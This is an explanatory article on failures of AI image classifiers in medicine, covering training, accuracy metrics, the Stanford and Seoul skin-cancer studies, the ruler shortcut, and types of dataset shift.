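# Documented failures of AI image classifiers in medicine and what they show about clinical use

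## How medical image classifiers are trained and scored

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a picture of the back of the eye, and assigns it to a category or gives each category a score. Most of the classifiers that researchers have studied since the mid-2010s are neural networks. A training procedure makes many small numerical adjustments to the network as it works through images that already carry a diagnosis, so nobody writes rules for recognising the disease. From about 2016, developers reported that such programs matched specialists on stored images. The results were often worse on images from other hospitals, on other groups of patients and in working clinics, in one well-known case because of a ruler in the photograph. Judging these reports requires knowing how classifiers are trained and what their accuracy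 figures measure.

### From labelled images to a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. The usual design for processing such grids is the convolutional neural network, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network slides a kernel, a small grid of adjustable numbers that is typically 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. One kernel may give large sums at horizontal edges and another at vertical ones, so each kernel produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers shrink these maps and run new kernels over them, and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers reduce the maps to one number per category, and a final function converts those numbers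 into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

Before training, the scores are worthless. Training consists of running batches of labelled images through the network and measuring, with a formula called the loss, how far the scores lie from the labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how the loss *L* would change with each adjustable number *w*, and every *w* moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

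*w* := *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for disease, so the model can learn any pattern of pixels that helps lower the loss. That includes shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease, such as a ruler or a hospital's marker.

A large network has over 20 million adjustable numbers, while medical collections range from a few thousand images to a couple of hundred thousand. A network can therefore partly memorise its training images (overfitting) and then do badly on new ones. To reduce this risk, developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They replace its last layer and continue training it on medical images. This practice, called transfer learning, is based on the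 idea that edges and textures are much the same in all kinds of images.

The benefit of the ImageNet head start is less clear than its popularity suggests. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained the same networks with and without it to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. A standard large network reached an AUC (explained below) of 96.7% with the head start and 96.4% without it. With only 5,000 training images, the scores were 94.6% and 92.2%, but much smaller networks still gained almost nothing. Some developers have since used medical images for the first stage of training as well. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan and colleagues (2025) first trained their system, PanDerm, on over 2 million skin images from 11 institutions. PanDerm is still at the research stage, according to a 2026 viewpoint article, *Local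 Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*.

### What the accuracy figures measure

To turn scores into decisions, somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a case. In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 skin lesions, of which 50 are melanomas (the deadliest common skin cancer) and 950 are harmless. The table shows the outcome at three thresholds.

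| Threshold | Melanomas flagged (of 50) | Harmless lesions flagged (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 30 | 19 | 60% | 98% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 95 | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 45 | 285 | 90% | 70% | 14% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50 at the middle threshold of 0.50. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears, 855 of 950. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, 40 of 135. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches five more melanomas but adds 190 false alarms. In *What is AI?*, a review for dermatologists, Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020) would like studies to report the number of biopsies per melanoma found, because each false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and take up a clinic appointment. If doctors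 biopsied every flagged lesion in the example, lowering the threshold would raise that number from 3.4 to 7.3.

The AUC does not move at all between the rows. Plotting sensitivity against specificity for every possible threshold gives a curve (the ROC curve), and the AUC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table is enough to estimate it. Sixty per cent of the melanomas score above 0.75, where they outrank 98% of the harmless lesions and share a band with the other 2%. Counting a shared band as half a win, they contribute 0.6 × 0.99. Doing the same for the lower bands gives

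0.6 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.35 ≈ 0.90.

That is a respectable AUC, but it is the same whether the classifier runs at the threshold that misses 20 melanomas or the one that misses five. The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. A clinic has to work at one threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't show how many cancers the clinic would miss there.

A good ranking also doesn't make the scores accurate as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example, 86 lesions score between 0.50 and 0.75, and 10 of them, or 12%, are melanomas. If the classifier were well calibrated, the share would be well over half. Halving every score would bring the predictions for these lesions closer to the observed 12% without changing the AUC.

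### Labels, and the patients behind them

All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. For skin cancer, the most trusted label comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope. Where no tissue exists, developers use expert opinion. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, from Google Research, used 16,114 cases that general practices had sent to dermatologists as photographs, and a rotating panel of three dermatologists supplied the reference diagnosis for the 963 cases in the test. Such a test measures agreement with dermatologists, so it cannot detect a mistake that the whole panel shares. In radiology, the cheapest source of labels is the written report that accompanies each scan. Yamashita and colleagues describe a program that extracted findings of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of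 the lung, from the text of CT reports. Labels made this way miss anything the radiologist left out and include any errors the program made in reading the text.

Much of the research on skin cancer relies on one public source, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a body founded in 2013. The core of the archive is dermoscopic images, which are taken through a lit magnifying lens that removes surface reflection to show deeper structures, and which look quite unlike ordinary photographs. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images. By 2025 it had 549,575 public images of all kinds and 1,203,229 in total, according to *From Principles to Practice*, a talk by Kurtansky, one of its administrators. *IMA++* (2025) puts the number of public dermoscopic images at more than 120,000. ISIC has also run yearly competitions since 2016, in which computer scientists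 train classifiers on its images.

HAM10000, the training set for the 2018 competition, is the best-known part of the archive. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe it in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. They assembled 10,015 images from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland and sorted them into seven diagnostic classes. They wanted more variety because 12,893 of the archive's 13,786 images at the time showed either melanomas or nevi (moles), and they thought this lack of variety explained why results were excellent in experiments but only moderate in clinics. Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images. For the rest, they accepted an unchanged appearance over repeated visits, the agreement of two experts, or microscopy of the living skin. They excluded out-of-focus images, lesions without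 pigment and cases where the pathologist was unsure, all of which occur in practice.

Their breakdown by source shows that melanoma can be far more common in a biopsied collection than in a mostly unbiopsied one. In the Queensland series, every lesion had a pathology report, and 342 of 2,259 images, or 15%, showed melanoma. In a Vienna series from a programme that monitors patients with many moles, only 1.2% of images had pathology, and 24 of 3,954, or 0.6%, showed melanoma. Biopsy does not explain the whole gap, because the two places also differ in sun exposure and in how the researchers selected images, and neither series is an unselected sample of a clinic's patients. If a classifier had the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the table's middle row, 59% of the lesions it flagged would be melanomas in the Queensland series and fewer than 5% in the Vienna series.

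Even that calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic. The benign lesions in a biopsied collection are ones that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to remove. Du‐Harpur and colleagues point out that such lesions may not be typical of benign lesions, and a classifier trained only on them has not learned from the moles and rashes that are common in clinics. Google Research's *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases* states that more than 90% of skin problems are not malignant.

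### Internal tests, external validation and prospective studies

Developers normally divide their images into a training set, a second set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set that they ideally use once, at the end. The second set is called the "validation set", but Yamashita and colleagues warn that doctors use "validation" to mean checking the finished product.

An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training images. It can detect memorisation if the training and test sets are properly separated. The skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, for example, contains several images of some lesions, so a careless split puts images of the same lesion in both sets. An internal test is nearly useless for detecting shortcuts. If a hospital photographs suspicious lesions with a ruler, the held-out images contain the ruler too, and a classifier that relies on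 it gets a higher test score.

External validation uses data from a different hospital, device, period or population. It exposes the classifier to dataset shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. However, the images are usually still stored ones, and they have usually been curated. A prospective study enrols patients and runs the classifier as cases arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand, so the results include blurred images and difficult diagnoses. Prospective studies cost far more and take far longer. Most of the early claims about classifiers came from internal tests.

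### The Stanford study of 2017

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reported the internal test that did the most to set expectations. The team gathered 129,450 images, only 3,374 of them dermoscopic, from 18 online collections and Stanford's own hospital. The images covered 2,032 skin diseases. Earlier studies had typically used fewer than a thousand images. The team took a Google network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 757 narrow disease classes. To score a broader class such as melanoma, they added up the scores of the narrow classes within it.

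The headline comparison used only biopsied lesions and consisted of three tasks:

- 65 common skin cancers (keratinocyte carcinomas) against 70 harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses, in photographs
- 33 melanomas against 97 moles, in photographs
- 71 melanomas against 40 moles, in dermoscopic images

Between 21 and 25 dermatologists took each test, deciding for every image whether to biopsy or treat, or to reassure the patient. A chart showed each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity as a single point alongside the classifier's ROC curve, and most of the points fell below the curve. The classifier's AUC was over 0.91 on all three tasks and changed by less than 0.03 on the full test sets of 707, 225 and 1,010 images.

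This was a real achievement, and later contests had similar results. Du‐Harpur and colleagues report that in the 2018 ISIC competition, 139 algorithms averaged 19 correct diagnoses out of 30, while the human readers averaged 17. But the Stanford comparison was narrower than "dermatologist-level" suggests. In each task the lesion was already known to belong to one of two families, and Esteva and colleagues counted only the scores from the relevant part of the disease tree. When the network sorted images into nine broad groups of skin disease, it was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% and 55.0% for two dermatologists, and many of those labels had not been confirmed by biopsy.

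The doctors saw only images, without the patient's history or a view of the rest of the skin. Du‐Harpur and colleagues note that experts reached a sensitivity of 81.2% in one large web-based reader study, while a Cochrane review reported 92% for dermatologists using dermoscopy. The cases differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that image-only tests underestimate clinicians. Esteva and colleagues had also removed blurred and distant images from the test sets. They compared the doctors with the classifier's whole curve, whereas a clinic would have to choose one threshold in advance.

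The mix of cases was also artificial, with melanomas making up 64% of the dermoscopic images that the dermatologists judged and 9% of the full dermoscopic set. A drop in prevalence of that size would hardly change the AUC but would sharply lower the positive predictive value. The test images came from Stanford, an Edinburgh library and the ISIC archive, and the paper lists all three as sources of the full dataset. Esteva and colleagues took care that no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets, but *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* still classes the test as internal and retrospective. The Esteva paper gives no results by skin tone, camera or hospital, and its training images are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the work from the start.

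Esteva and colleagues called for further research in a "real-world, clinical setting". Mukherjee (2017) reported in the *Fortune* article *Stanford’s Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist* that the accuracy rate was about 91%, which treats an AUC as the percentage of correct answers.

Esteva and colleagues concluded that their network concentrated on the lesions and ignored the background. They based this on heat maps for nine example images, which marked the pixels that most influenced the output. Nine images are very few to support that conclusion, and in 2018 a Stanford group reported that its skin-cancer classifier had learned a shortcut, treating rulers as a sign of malignancy.

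## The 2018 skin-lesion case: what the developers and the first outside testers reported

The Stanford group mentioned the rulers in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a commentary in the October 2018 issue of the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. They were responding to two letters about a different classifier, which Seung Seog Han and colleagues in Seoul had published earlier that year and put online for anyone to try. One letter came from Han's own team. The other, *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis* (Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues, 2018), came from a team based mainly at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They tested Han's network on 100 skin cancers, and its first diagnosis was correct for 29 of them. The rulers and the 29 correct diagnoses concern two different networks, which retellings sometimes confuse.

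### Han's network and its published results

Han's team trained its network on 19,398 ordinary photographs rather than dermoscopic images. The photographs came from the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, a public collection called MED-NODE, and online atlases of skin disease. The team started from ResNet-152, a ready-made network from Microsoft. The network scored each photograph for 12 conditions. Four were cancers: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, and intraepithelial carcinoma, an early form confined to the skin's surface layer. The other eight included moles, warts, and seborrheic keratoses.

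The network had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 85.5% on held-out Asan photographs, according to the table in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. The figures on photographs from Edinburgh were 0.89, 85.1% and 81.3%. The team also gave 480 of the photographs to 16 dermatologists, who did about as well as the network.

None of the training images came from the Edinburgh collection. *Assessment of deep neural networks* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020), a later study by the same group, describes the Edinburgh patients as mainly white. So the developers had already done an external validation on a different population, and the AUC had fallen by only 0.02.

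The 0.91 is probably an average of AUCs for single diseases, each measuring how well the score for one disease separated that disease from the other 11. Han's team also reported some of these AUCs separately, such as 0.96 for melanoma and 0.83 for squamous cell carcinoma. The systematic review, however, describes the task as telling benign from malignant lesions.

### The test on 100 cancers

Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues opened their letter by calling the Korean work a "landmark contribution". Their subtitle, "Hype or Reality?", suggests that they wanted to know whether published results like Han's would hold up elsewhere. Their test cases were ordinary photographs from the ISIC archive of 40 basal cell carcinomas, 37 melanomas and 23 squamous cell carcinomas.

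With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 29% runs from about 21% to 39%. That is narrow enough to establish that the network's first answer was usually wrong on images of this kind, so a website user who submitted a similar photograph and believed that answer would usually have got the wrong diagnosis. The sample is too small to establish much more, and especially too small to compare the three cancers.

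The choice of cases limits the test more than the number of cases does. All 100 lesions were cancers, so the test could not measure specificity or produce an AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions. The choice of cases also made the accuracy figure depend heavily on the mix of diseases. A program that labelled every lesion "basal cell carcinoma" would have scored 40 out of 100, higher than the network.

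The test also can't show why the network did badly. The ISIC photographs came from different places than the training photographs, and they probably differed in the patients' skin, the cameras and the framing. Framing is a plausible cause, because every image in the Edinburgh collection, where the network had done well, was cropped around the lesion. Han and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that image quality and composition are likely to affect an algorithm more than a human reader. But several things changed at once, so the test can't separate the effect of framing from that of skin type or the choice of diseases.

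Han's team published its reply online on 1 June 2018, the same day as the New York letter. Han, Lim and colleagues (2018) titled it *Interpretation of the Outputs of a Deep Learning Model Trained with a Skin Cancer Dataset*. The two sets of results are easiest to misread when interpreting the model's outputs.

### Why 29% does not contradict an AUC of 0.91

In their 2020 review, Du‐Harpur and colleagues write that performance dropped from an AUC of 0.91 to 29 correct diagnoses out of 100, "which would imply a far lower area under the curve". The 29 correct diagnoses don't imply a lower AUC, because the AUC depends on how the scores for one disease compare across lesions, while first-choice accuracy depends on how the scores for different diseases compare within each lesion.

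The two can be far apart. In this invented example, a network gives every melanoma the scores in the first row of this table and every mole the scores in the second.

| Lesion | Melanoma score | Mole score | Ten other conditions together | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Mole (wrong) |
| Mole | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Mole (right) |

Every melanoma has a higher melanoma score than every mole, so the AUC for melanoma is 1. A clinic that flagged every lesion with a melanoma score above 0.20 would catch all the melanomas with no false alarms. Yet the network's first choice is wrong for every melanoma, so its first-choice accuracy would be zero on a test set containing only melanomas. A similar pattern can easily occur when the training images contain many more moles than melanomas, because the network then learns to give ambiguous lesions a higher score for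 mole than for melanoma.

Accuracy can also be high when AUC is low. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions with 50 melanomas, a program that gives every lesion the same scores and calls them all harmless is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

Real figures show the same thing less dramatically. Han and colleagues report both measures for the newer network they tested in 2020. Across 32 skin conditions at a Seoul hospital, its AUC averaged 0.931, while its first choice was right an average of 42.6% of the time. Across ten conditions in the Edinburgh collection, its average AUC was almost the same, 0.939, but its first-choice accuracy was 53.0%.

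Accuracy also depends on how many conditions the network can choose from. The newer network scored 178 conditions, but the Seoul test contained only 32 of them. When the researchers discarded the outputs for the other 146, the network's top three answers included the correct diagnosis more often than those of the physicians who had examined the patients. When all 178 outputs were kept, the physicians' top three included it more often.

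Doctors do not score highly on this measure either when they have only photographs. In the same 2020 study, dermatologists who chose from the 32 conditions got the first diagnosis right 37.7% of the time. That score is not directly comparable with the 29% because the 2018 test used different images and a different list of answers. But readers who take 29% as a sign of a broken program probably overestimate how well specialists do from photographs alone.

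The total of 29 also doesn't distinguish between less serious and potentially fatal mistakes, because it is based on exact diagnoses. If the network labeled a basal cell carcinoma as a squamous cell carcinoma, the answer counted as wrong, though either diagnosis should lead to a biopsy. Labeling a melanoma as a mole also counted as wrong, and that mistake could kill the patient.

None of this shows that the network performed well on the ISIC photographs. A score of 29 out of 100 is compatible with an AUC that stayed near 0.9 on them or one that fell sharply. Finding out which happened would require benign lesions from the same source, photographed in the same way, and the network's scores for all of them.

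### The ruler remark

Narla and colleagues noticed that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. They explained that photographs with rulers in their data more often showed malignant lesions, so the network had learned to associate the two. Doctors have more reason to measure a lesion that worries them, which would produce that pattern.

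This remark came from a commentary that reported no experiment and did not say how many photographs contained rulers or how far a ruler raised the score. The effect could therefore have been almost any size. If rulers appeared in 30% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones, a program that looked only for rulers would have an AUC of 0.60, and a network with an AUC above 0.9 would have to be using a great deal besides the ruler. If the shares were 90% and 10%, looking only for rulers would give an AUC of 0.90. The popular claim that the network had learned to detect rulers instead of cancer assumes something like the second case, which the remark does not support. Measuring the effect requires comparing scores for the same lesion with and without the ruler, as other researchers later did with skin markings and scale bars.

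Esteva and colleagues did not report the finding in their 2017 *Nature* paper, though retellings also tend to credit it to that paper. Three of the commentary's five authors, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, had also worked on the 2017 paper. Judging by this overlap, the classifier with the ruler problem was probably the 2017 network or a closely related one. The remark certainly wasn't about Han's network, so it can't explain why that network got 71 cancers wrong.

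Even so, the remark is good evidence that the shortcut existed. The developers could see that rulers and malignancy went together in the training images, which outsiders did not have. They also had little to gain from inventing a flaw in their own work. But their report gives no reason to think they found every shortcut. A network could use differences in lighting or in how cameras compress their files just as well as it uses rulers, and those differences are harder for a person to spot.

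Narla and colleagues write that the clinical impact of these tools depends on their scalability, their accuracy and their "generalizability across a range of diagnostic scenarios". Han's website was arguably scalable already, since anyone with an internet connection could use it. That made generalizability more pressing, because a public program will receive photographs unlike the ones it was trained on.

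### The 2020 validation on 10,426 cases

In 2020 Han's group published a far larger test, this time including benign lesions and the diagnoses of doctors who had seen the patients. The group used a newer network than in 2018, which it had trained on 1,106,886 cropped images from the Asan Medical Center and websites, and had added a component that finds lesions in uncropped photographs. It did not change this network for the 2020 study, and it kept two thresholds it had set in earlier work.

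The test cases came from Severance Hospital, also in Seoul. Han and colleagues searched its archive from January 2008 to March 2019 for adults with a single biopsied lesion that was one of 43 types of skin growth. They excluded 750 cases because they could not locate the lesion from the photographs and records, and another 66 because the images were poor. Of the remaining 10,426 cases, 1,222 (11.7%) were malignant. They compared the classifier with 65 attending physicians, who had examined the patients and written their diagnoses on the biopsy requests.

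Each physician could list up to three diagnoses. The researchers compared the network's stricter threshold with the physician's first diagnosis, and its looser threshold with a more cautious reading in which a case counted as flagged if any listed diagnosis was a cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, stricter threshold | 62.7% | 90.0% | 45.4% |
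| Physicians, first diagnosis | 70.2% | 95.6% | 68.1% |
| Network, looser threshold | 79.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% |
| Physicians, any of three diagnoses | 88.1% | 83.8% | 41.9% |

The physicians did better on every measure in both comparisons. At its stricter threshold, the network missed cancer in about 90 more patients than the physicians' first diagnoses did, and it raised false alarms for roughly 920 patients, compared with the physicians' 405. It did catch more of the squamous cell carcinomas at that threshold, 70.9% compared with the physicians' 65.8%, but there were only 158 cases and the difference could be due to chance.

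The network performed fairly well at another hospital, with an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.896 in the group's earlier internal test of 386 cases. A second part of the study suggests that the physicians' lead over the network came from having information beyond the photographs. The researchers gave 44 dermatologists 30 cases each, with only photographs to go on. Their first diagnoses had a sensitivity of 65.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. On the same cases, the network at its stricter threshold had a sensitivity of 66.9% and a specificity of 87.4%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

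The network matched dermatologists who had only pictures but did worse than physicians who saw the patients in person. In these 1,320 cases, the attending physicians' first diagnosis named the exact disease 68.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the network and 37.7% for the picture-only dermatologists. Han and colleagues attribute the physicians' advantage to medical history, referral notes and physical examination. They add that diagnosing from photographs alone is an unfamiliar task, which may have lowered the 44 dermatologists' scores. The physicians and the dermatologists were also different people, so the 30-point gap between them is not due entirely to information. The gap is still very large, and the 2017 Stanford comparison could not have revealed it because it used only pictures.

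Every case in the archive had gone to biopsy, so the study missed any cancer that a physician had mistaken for something harmless before sending the patient home. The physicians' true sensitivity was therefore probably lower than 70.2%. The archive also lacks the harmless lesions that physicians recognised at a glance. Including them would have raised the physicians' specificity and perhaps the network's. Nearly all the photographs were good ones taken in a hospital, and the researchers did not fix an analysis plan in advance. They say that photographs taken by the public need a separate test and that only a prospective study could confirm any benefit to patients.

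By 2020 Han's group was also listing "false hidden features", such as the composition of the image and markings on the skin, among the reasons a network might do well in an internal test and badly elsewhere. They offered their two outside collections, Severance and Edinburgh, partly as a check that the network had learned real signs of disease. An outside collection is a good check against habits peculiar to one hospital but a weak one against habits that hospitals share, such as placing a ruler next to a lesion that looks dangerous. Many of the Severance photographs contained a surgical ruler or a marker that pointed out the lesion for biopsy, whether it later proved benign or malignant. A network that had learned to associate rulers with cancer would have gained little from the rulers in these photographs, unless the doctors had used them more often when they were worried. The published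 results do not separate the photographs with rulers from those without.

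## Why training rewards the wrong cue and accuracy changes between populations

The ruler shortcut that the Stanford developers reported was a normal result of training, because any feature that predicts the label helps lower the loss. Even one such feature can distort a score.

### The ruler calculation

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 skin photographs, a ruler appears beside 120 of the 200 malignant lesions and 80 of the 800 benign ones.

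| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| No ruler | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| All photographs | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A ruler in the photograph raises the probability of malignancy from 20% to 60%. Rulers appear in 60% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of malignancy by this ratio, which takes them from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 1.5 (a probability of 60%).

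The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the program gave to the correct label. A program that gives every photograph a 20% probability of cancer has a loss of 0.50. A program that checks only for a ruler, and gives 60% if there is one and 10% if there isn't, has a loss of 0.39, which is about a fifth lower even though the program ignores the skin.

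A real network would also use the lesion's appearance. Suppose that among malignant lesions, appearance doesn't affect the chance of a ruler being in the photograph, and that the same is true among benign ones. A ruler then multiplies the odds of malignancy by six for every lesion. In a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, the ruler carries no information, but the network still multiplies the odds by six. A lesion that should score 20% now scores 60%, and one that should score 5% scores 24%. If the clinic flags scores above 50%, it will flag every lesion that should score more than about 14%.

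In a clinic that never uses rulers, the error goes the other way. The missing ruler multiplies the odds by 0.44 (40% divided by 90%), so a lesion that should score 50% scores 31%, and the clinic doesn't flag it. An AUC measured inside either clinic would barely reveal the problem, because all the lesions' odds change by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. The AUC loses only what the ruler had added to it.

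The independence assumption is probably false for rulers, because doctors tend to measure lesions that look worrying. The lesion's appearance therefore already gives some of the same information as the ruler, so a well-fitted network would multiply by less than six. The full factor of six is more realistic when the doctor measured the lesion because of something the camera cannot record, such as a patient's remark that the mole has grown.

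The same two errors appear with real images. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat shortcuts as a calibration problem, because ordinary training fits the scores to how common the disease is among images with the cue and among images without it. They trained classifiers to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, using data in which 75% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and 75% of the other X-rays showed none. On test images where drains were equally common with and without a collapsed lung, one classifier's scores were too high when there was a drain and too low when there wasn't. That classifier used a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, so this earlier training did not remove the problem.

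### Why an internal test cannot reveal the problem

Held-out photographs from the same source also contain the rulers, so a network that ignored them would score worse. Developers who compare versions on these photographs will therefore tend to pick one that uses the ruler. Collecting more photographs from the same hospitals doesn't help, because the network learns the same 60% and 10% figures more precisely.

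Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy problem to show how a network can learn the wrong cue. They trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to use position. The training images didn't indicate which rule the researchers wanted. Shape would have worked equally well on those images, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

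Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Developers therefore have to guess which differences to test. A test that varied the size of the stars and moons would have exposed pixel counting but not the reliance on position.

### Why easy features often come first

When two features both predict the label, networks often learn the easier one. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network's architecture, training data, loss and training algorithm determine which features are easy to learn. The star-and-moon network, for example, had separate adjustable numbers for every position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same kernel everywhere, which makes position much harder to use. Cross-entropy also contributes, because once a simple feature has made the loss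 small, further training does little to make the network learn a harder one.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures, so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 always came with a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference to the output. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and training methods meant to improve robustness all gave the same result.

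In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that training can favor a shortcut over the true rule in one very simple network. The correct label in their task depends on whether two inputs agree or differ, so neither input is useful alone. They added a third input, the shortcut, which matches the label in most of the training examples. Early in training, the network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples confidently, so those examples contribute little to each training step, and learning slows before the network has picked up the true rule. The trained network is right on almost all examples where the shortcut matches the label and wrong on almost all the others. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

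The proof covers an extreme case, in which exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. The invented training set is far from that extreme, since 160 of its 1,000 photographs are exceptions (80 malignant lesions without a ruler and 80 benign ones with one). For a shortcut of fixed strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, while retaining the shortcut. This resembles the ruler calculation, where the network combines both kinds of evidence. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested models on medical images and found that the models' reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut was associated with the diagnosis in the training data.

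The preference for easy features depends partly on the activation function, the small formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested different activation functions on similar digit-and-vehicle pictures. Some steered the network towards the vehicles, although it still recognised them less accurately than a network whose training pictures left no ambiguity. The preference may also help to detect shortcuts. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that, under their assumptions, a network's outputs early in training already separate the examples that contain the shortcut.

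A ruler's straight edge and regular marks are plausibly easier to learn than a melanoma's irregular borders and colours. But even a hard-to-learn cue would lower the loss in the invented data, so the problem doesn't depend on networks tending to learn easy features.

### Four ways in which new data can differ

Rulers are one example of dataset shift. A classifier estimates *p*(*y* ∣ *x*), the probability of each label *y* given an image *x*. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sorted the differences between training data and clinical data by which probability changes, and named each type. The table simplifies their scheme.

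| What changes | Symbol | Name | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of images | *p*(*x*) | Population shift | Most training scans show older patients' brains, and the clinic also treats younger people |
| How common the disease is | *p*(*y*) | Prevalence shift | A study recruits as many sick people as healthy ones, and the clinic screens the public |
| How the findings appear | *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) | Manifestation shift or acquisition shift | Patients in one region reach the scanner at a later stage of disease, or the clinic has a weaker MRI scanner |
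| How people label an image | *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) | Annotation shift | Two hospitals use different grading scales, or trainees do the labelling instead of senior radiologists |

The third row has two names because either the body or the equipment can differ. Castro and colleagues distinguish the two by adding a symbol, *z*, for the patient's actual anatomy. In a manifestation shift, the disease affects the anatomy differently, while in an acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image. The clinic that always uses a ruler has an acquisition shift because the skin is the same but the share of benign photographs with a ruler has risen from 10% to 100%.

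The rows aren't independent. The joint probability of an image and a label can be written as *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) or as *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* ∣ *x*). If melanoma becomes rarer and nothing else about the disease changes, *p*(*x*) changes because fewer images show melanoma, and *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) changes because any given suspicious-looking lesion is less likely to be melanoma.

Castro and colleagues work out what stays fixed between populations by asking whether the disease caused the image or the image caused the label. They imagine editing the image and ask whether the label would change. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a biopsy result, so for biopsy labels the disease caused the image, and *p*(*x* ∣ *y*) can stay the same while prevalence changes. The edit could well change the opinion of a doctor who labels the photograph by eye. In that case the image causes the label, and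 *p*(*y* ∣ *x*) can stay the same while the patients change. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood results.

Developers can correct some types of change more easily than others. A change in the range of patients does little harm if the training data included similar patients and the model is flexible enough. Developers can adjust for a known change in prevalence with a simple calculation. When the same findings look different or hospitals label them differently, Castro and colleagues see no general solution without strong assumptions or new labels.

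Equipment changes can also be hard to simulate. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that conventional stress tests on mammograms predicted almost no loss of accuracy from a change of scanner, but accuracy dropped substantially on real images from other scanners. The paper's method predicted the direction of the change for 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but it also underestimated the size.

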